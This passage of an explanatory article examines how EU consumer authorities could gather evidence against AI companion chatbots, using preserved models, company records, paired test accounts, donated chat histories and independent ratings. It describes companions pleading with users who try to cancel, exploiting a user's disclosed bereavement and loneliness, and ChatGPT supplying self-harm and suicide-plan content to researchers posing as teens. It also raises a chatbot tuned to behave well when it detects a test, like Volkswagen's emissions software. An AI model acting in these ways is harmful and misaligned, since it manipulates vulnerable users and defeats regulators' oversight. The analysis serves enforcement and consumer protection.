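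Some behaviour appears only in long conversations. Goutbeek describes tests of ChatGPT by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT explained how to self-harm within two minutes, but produced a detailed suicide plan and note only after 65 minutes. A one-hour test would have missed the plan, and B's dependence took months to develop.

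The company may have replaced the model by the time of a hearing. It can still be held liable for what the old model did, and an authority can still ask for an order against repetition. But the authority's experts can no longer test the version that B used, and the company can argue that the problem has gone. The authority should therefore seek an early order to preserve the model, its instructions and the relevant logs. Companies can keep old versions usable. OpenAI, for example, withdrew GPT-4o but brought it back within days when users who had become attached to it protested.

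An authority has to prove a pattern if it challenges a design shared across conversations, such as using what users confide to keep them from cancelling, but it does not have to reconstruct every conversation.

### The company's own records

The CPC Regulation gives national authorities access to any relevant documents and data, in any format. They could ask what the company rewarded the model for during training, what instructions it gave the chatbot about departing users, and how different cancellation messages affected renewals. The US Federal Trade Commission made a similar demand in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's developer, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots and how they test the chatbots for harm.

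For A, the most valuable record would be the log of what the system retrieved from memory when he tried to cancel. If it retrieved a note about his wife's death and the plea then mentioned her, the authority would have nearly direct proof that the company's software had used a known misfortune. For B, the conversation history could be independent evidence of dependence if B had already written about failing to cut down when the plea arrived.

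The authority might also ask the company to rerun the preserved model on the stored histories of 500 users who had tried to cancel. The model would answer each user many times, first with the full history and then with every mention of loneliness removed. If the share of replies containing a plea fell from 60% to 10%, the model was evidently responding to loneliness. The test could not show how a plea affects people, because no users would read the replies. It is also uncertain whether a power to demand existing data allows an authority to order a new experiment, though a company that expected a good result might volunteer to run one.

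To protect privacy, an authority should limit what it collects. It rarely needs to read thousands of intimate conversations, and it can often ask for counts or for records without names. A more basic problem is that a company may never have compared lonely users with others, in which case an order for internal experiments would produce nothing. The training objective and the complaints should still exist.

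Competitors and consumer organisations cannot inspect a company's records on their own. In a representative action, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, but the consumer organisation must first present the evidence reasonably available to it.

ECC-Net wants traders to have to prove that consumers knowingly agreed to a subscription, because individuals and under-resourced authorities struggle to prove otherwise. That would help someone whose free trial became a paid plan without their noticing, but it would do little for A or B, who knew what they were buying. The DSA Observatory's proposal to shift the burden of proof on exploitative design fits their problem better.

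### Making a company support its claims

Article 12 reverses the burden of proof for a trader's factual claims. A court or authority can require the trader to support them and may treat them as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. Otherwise, according to recital 21, national law determines who has to prove what.

If a company advertises that its companion reduces loneliness, an authority can ask for the research behind the claim. The company might cite the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, but it would have to explain why results from a companion that researchers built on GPT-4 apply to its own product.

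It could also help A if the cancellation message he received contained a factual claim that can be checked. Suppose the companion tells him that everything he said about his wife will disappear that night. The company would have to show that this was true. If it keeps the data for 90 days so that customers can return, the statement is false, and the authority has a case about a misleading practice that it can prove without measuring anyone's emotions.

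B's message contains less to check. "Please don't leave me again" makes no factual claim, and the company would describe "I'll be lonely" as part of the fiction. An authority might try to use Article 12 against the company's own defence, for example a statement that it never trained the chatbot to resist goodbyes. The article refers to claims "in relation to a commercial practice", which could cover such a statement. But the drafters probably had in mind claims that traders make to consumers, so an authority would do better to demand the training records.

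### Test accounts

The CPC Regulation allows authorities to make test purchases under a false identity. An official could subscribe as a 68-year-old widower, mention his wife's death in the first conversation and try to cancel ten days later. The test would reproduce A's situation fairly well, and a recording would show what the companion did with the information.

One such account can prove that a plea occurred, but not that the company singles out bereaved people. To prove that kind of targeting, an authority needs pairs of accounts that differ in only one respect, such as whether the user mentions spending evenings alone. If the companion pleaded with 120 of 200 users who mentioned this and 30 of 200 who did not, the difference would be strong evidence that the system treats lonely people differently. The test by DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC did not include such pairs.

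Failing to find a plea proves much less than finding one. If a companion pleads in 2% of cancellations, an authority that tries ten cancellations has about a four in five chance of seeing no plea. It would need roughly 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Software can play the users, which makes that many attempts practical.

Software is less helpful in B's case. It can send eight months of messages in a weekend, but a companion that checks the date might respond differently than it would over eight real months. The software also cannot become dependent on the companion. A test could support B's account by showing that the companion grows more insistent as a relationship lengthens, but the authority would need other evidence of how this affected B.

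A company might also make its chatbot behave well whenever a conversation looks like a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. In 2016 Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million under the national rules that implement the Directive, so a case about hidden software behaviour is possible. Measurements on the road had helped to expose the gap between test and normal emissions, and the equivalent for a companion chatbot would be conversations with real users.

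### Conversations donated by users

Under EU data protection law, users can ask a company for a copy of their personal data and then give it to an authority or consumer organisation. A chat history donated this way avoids the main weakness of test accounts, because it shows how the companion responded to a real user who was lonely or dependent.

B's chat history would be the best available evidence of how the relationship changed. It would show the first affectionate messages, the first attempt to use the app less and the plea in the eighth month. A's would show exactly what he had said about his wife and how the companion repeated it. Neither would include the company's instructions to the model. If the company disputed that a copy was complete, an authority could check it against the company's logs.

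People who donate their conversations are not typical users. Someone who feels betrayed is more likely to volunteer than someone who cancelled without difficulty or still enjoys the companion. If 90 of 100 donors received pleas, that does not show that 90% of users do. A consumer organisation could reduce this bias by recruiting several hundred new subscribers and asking them to share their conversations from the start, before anyone knew who would have trouble leaving. It would have to handle the material carefully, partly because users talk about other people. B's history, for example, probably includes a lot about B's sister, who has not agreed to share it.

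### Safety ratings for companions

The methods described so far produce evidence for one case at a time. Goutbeek proposes permanent, independent testing modelled on Euro NCAP, the programme that has crash-tested new cars and published star ratings since 1997. Euro NCAP cannot give manufacturers orders, but buyers pay attention to its ratings. The Rover 100 received one star in 1997, demand collapsed, and the manufacturer stopped making it. Goutbeek cites research in which the proportion of serious injuries was 23% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars.

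A similar body could test companions for manipulation, among other things, and repeat the tests when models change. Regular testing would make it less of a problem if a model is no longer available by the hearing, because results for the old version would already exist. Goutbeek suggests several possible hosts, including the EU's AI Office and a new non-profit. He also wants the law to stop companies from blocking independent tests through their terms of service or by technical means.

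Ratings would be most useful for assessing professional diligence, because they would show which practices competitors do without. They would reveal little about whether B had become dependent or why B renewed. The comparison with cars is also limited because two cars of the same model crash in much the same way, whereas two users' companions may have learned quite different habits. Testers would need many kinds of simulated user, and a company could still tune its chatbot to do well with them.

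### What authorities have done so far

No court or consumer authority appears to have applied the Directive to an AI companion. Goutbeek's review of the law on companions, published in April 2026, mentions no such case, although a small national decision could easily escape notice. The Dutch decision against Epic Games concerned a video game shop.

The best-known European action against a companion chatbot was brought under data protection law. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data through Replika, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had given them inadequate privacy information and had no effective age checks, even though it said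 minors could not use the service. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained its model. It did not decide whether Replika exploited lonely users to keep them paying.

In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a consumer-law case against the Chinese company DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly enough that its general-purpose chatbot's answers might be false. The authority later closed the case after DeepSeek made commitments.

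Officials could check most of these points without reading users' conversations. A privacy notice is public, a missing age check is obvious at sign-up, and anyone can see whether a warning appears on the screen. An authority alleging that a companion chatbot exploited B's attachment would have to investigate months of private conversation. That difficulty and the legal uncertainty about loneliness and dependence probably help explain why cases have begun on other grounds.

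Data protection law could still help A. An authority could ask what legal basis the company had for using his remarks about his wife to discourage him from cancelling.

### Enforcement by the Commission

National authorities work together on consumer cases in a network under the CPC Regulation. The European Commission helps them coordinate but cannot currently enforce the rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). The law firm Freshfields says the Commission's 2024 review found that EU law already covered many problematic online practices but was inconsistently or insufficiently enforced.

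The Commission has proposed a new CPC Regulation alongside the Digital Fairness Act. According to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026), it would let the Commission investigate large cases directly and set deadlines for important steps in cases that national authorities handle jointly. Non-EU companies would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU, much as ECC-Net had asked.

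These powers help explain why the Commission wants to replace the Directive with a regulation. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, enforcement is a more important reason than harmonisation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, without national legislation. Article 35(6) of the Digital Fairness Act proposal would let it impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities would keep the present minimum of 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

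The difference could be large for a companion chatbot company with most of its customers outside the member states concerned. If it earned €100 million worldwide and €10 million in those states, national law would have to set the maximum fine at €400,000 or more, while the Commission could impose up to €6 million.

But the Commission could act only against "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the present CPC Regulation, that means harm in at least two-thirds of member states, together home to at least two-thirds of the EU's population. If the new regulation keeps that threshold, a companion available in 18 or more countries might qualify, but national authorities would still handle one sold only in Dutch. Three retail associations accept that a stronger role for the Commission could help against foreign companies that ignore EU rules, if its powers are clearly defined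 and proportionate.

Central enforcement would make it easier to pay for long tests and analyse a company's records, and one investigation could replace several, but the conversations would still be private. Goutbeek notes that disputes over social media under the Digital Services Act have lasted for years, partly because regulators must prove that a design creates a serious enough risk, and he expects proof to be even harder for companion chatbots. The Commission could not use the new Act against conduct that ended before the Act applied, so a case about a plea that A or B received in 2026 would remain with national authorities and courts under the Directive.
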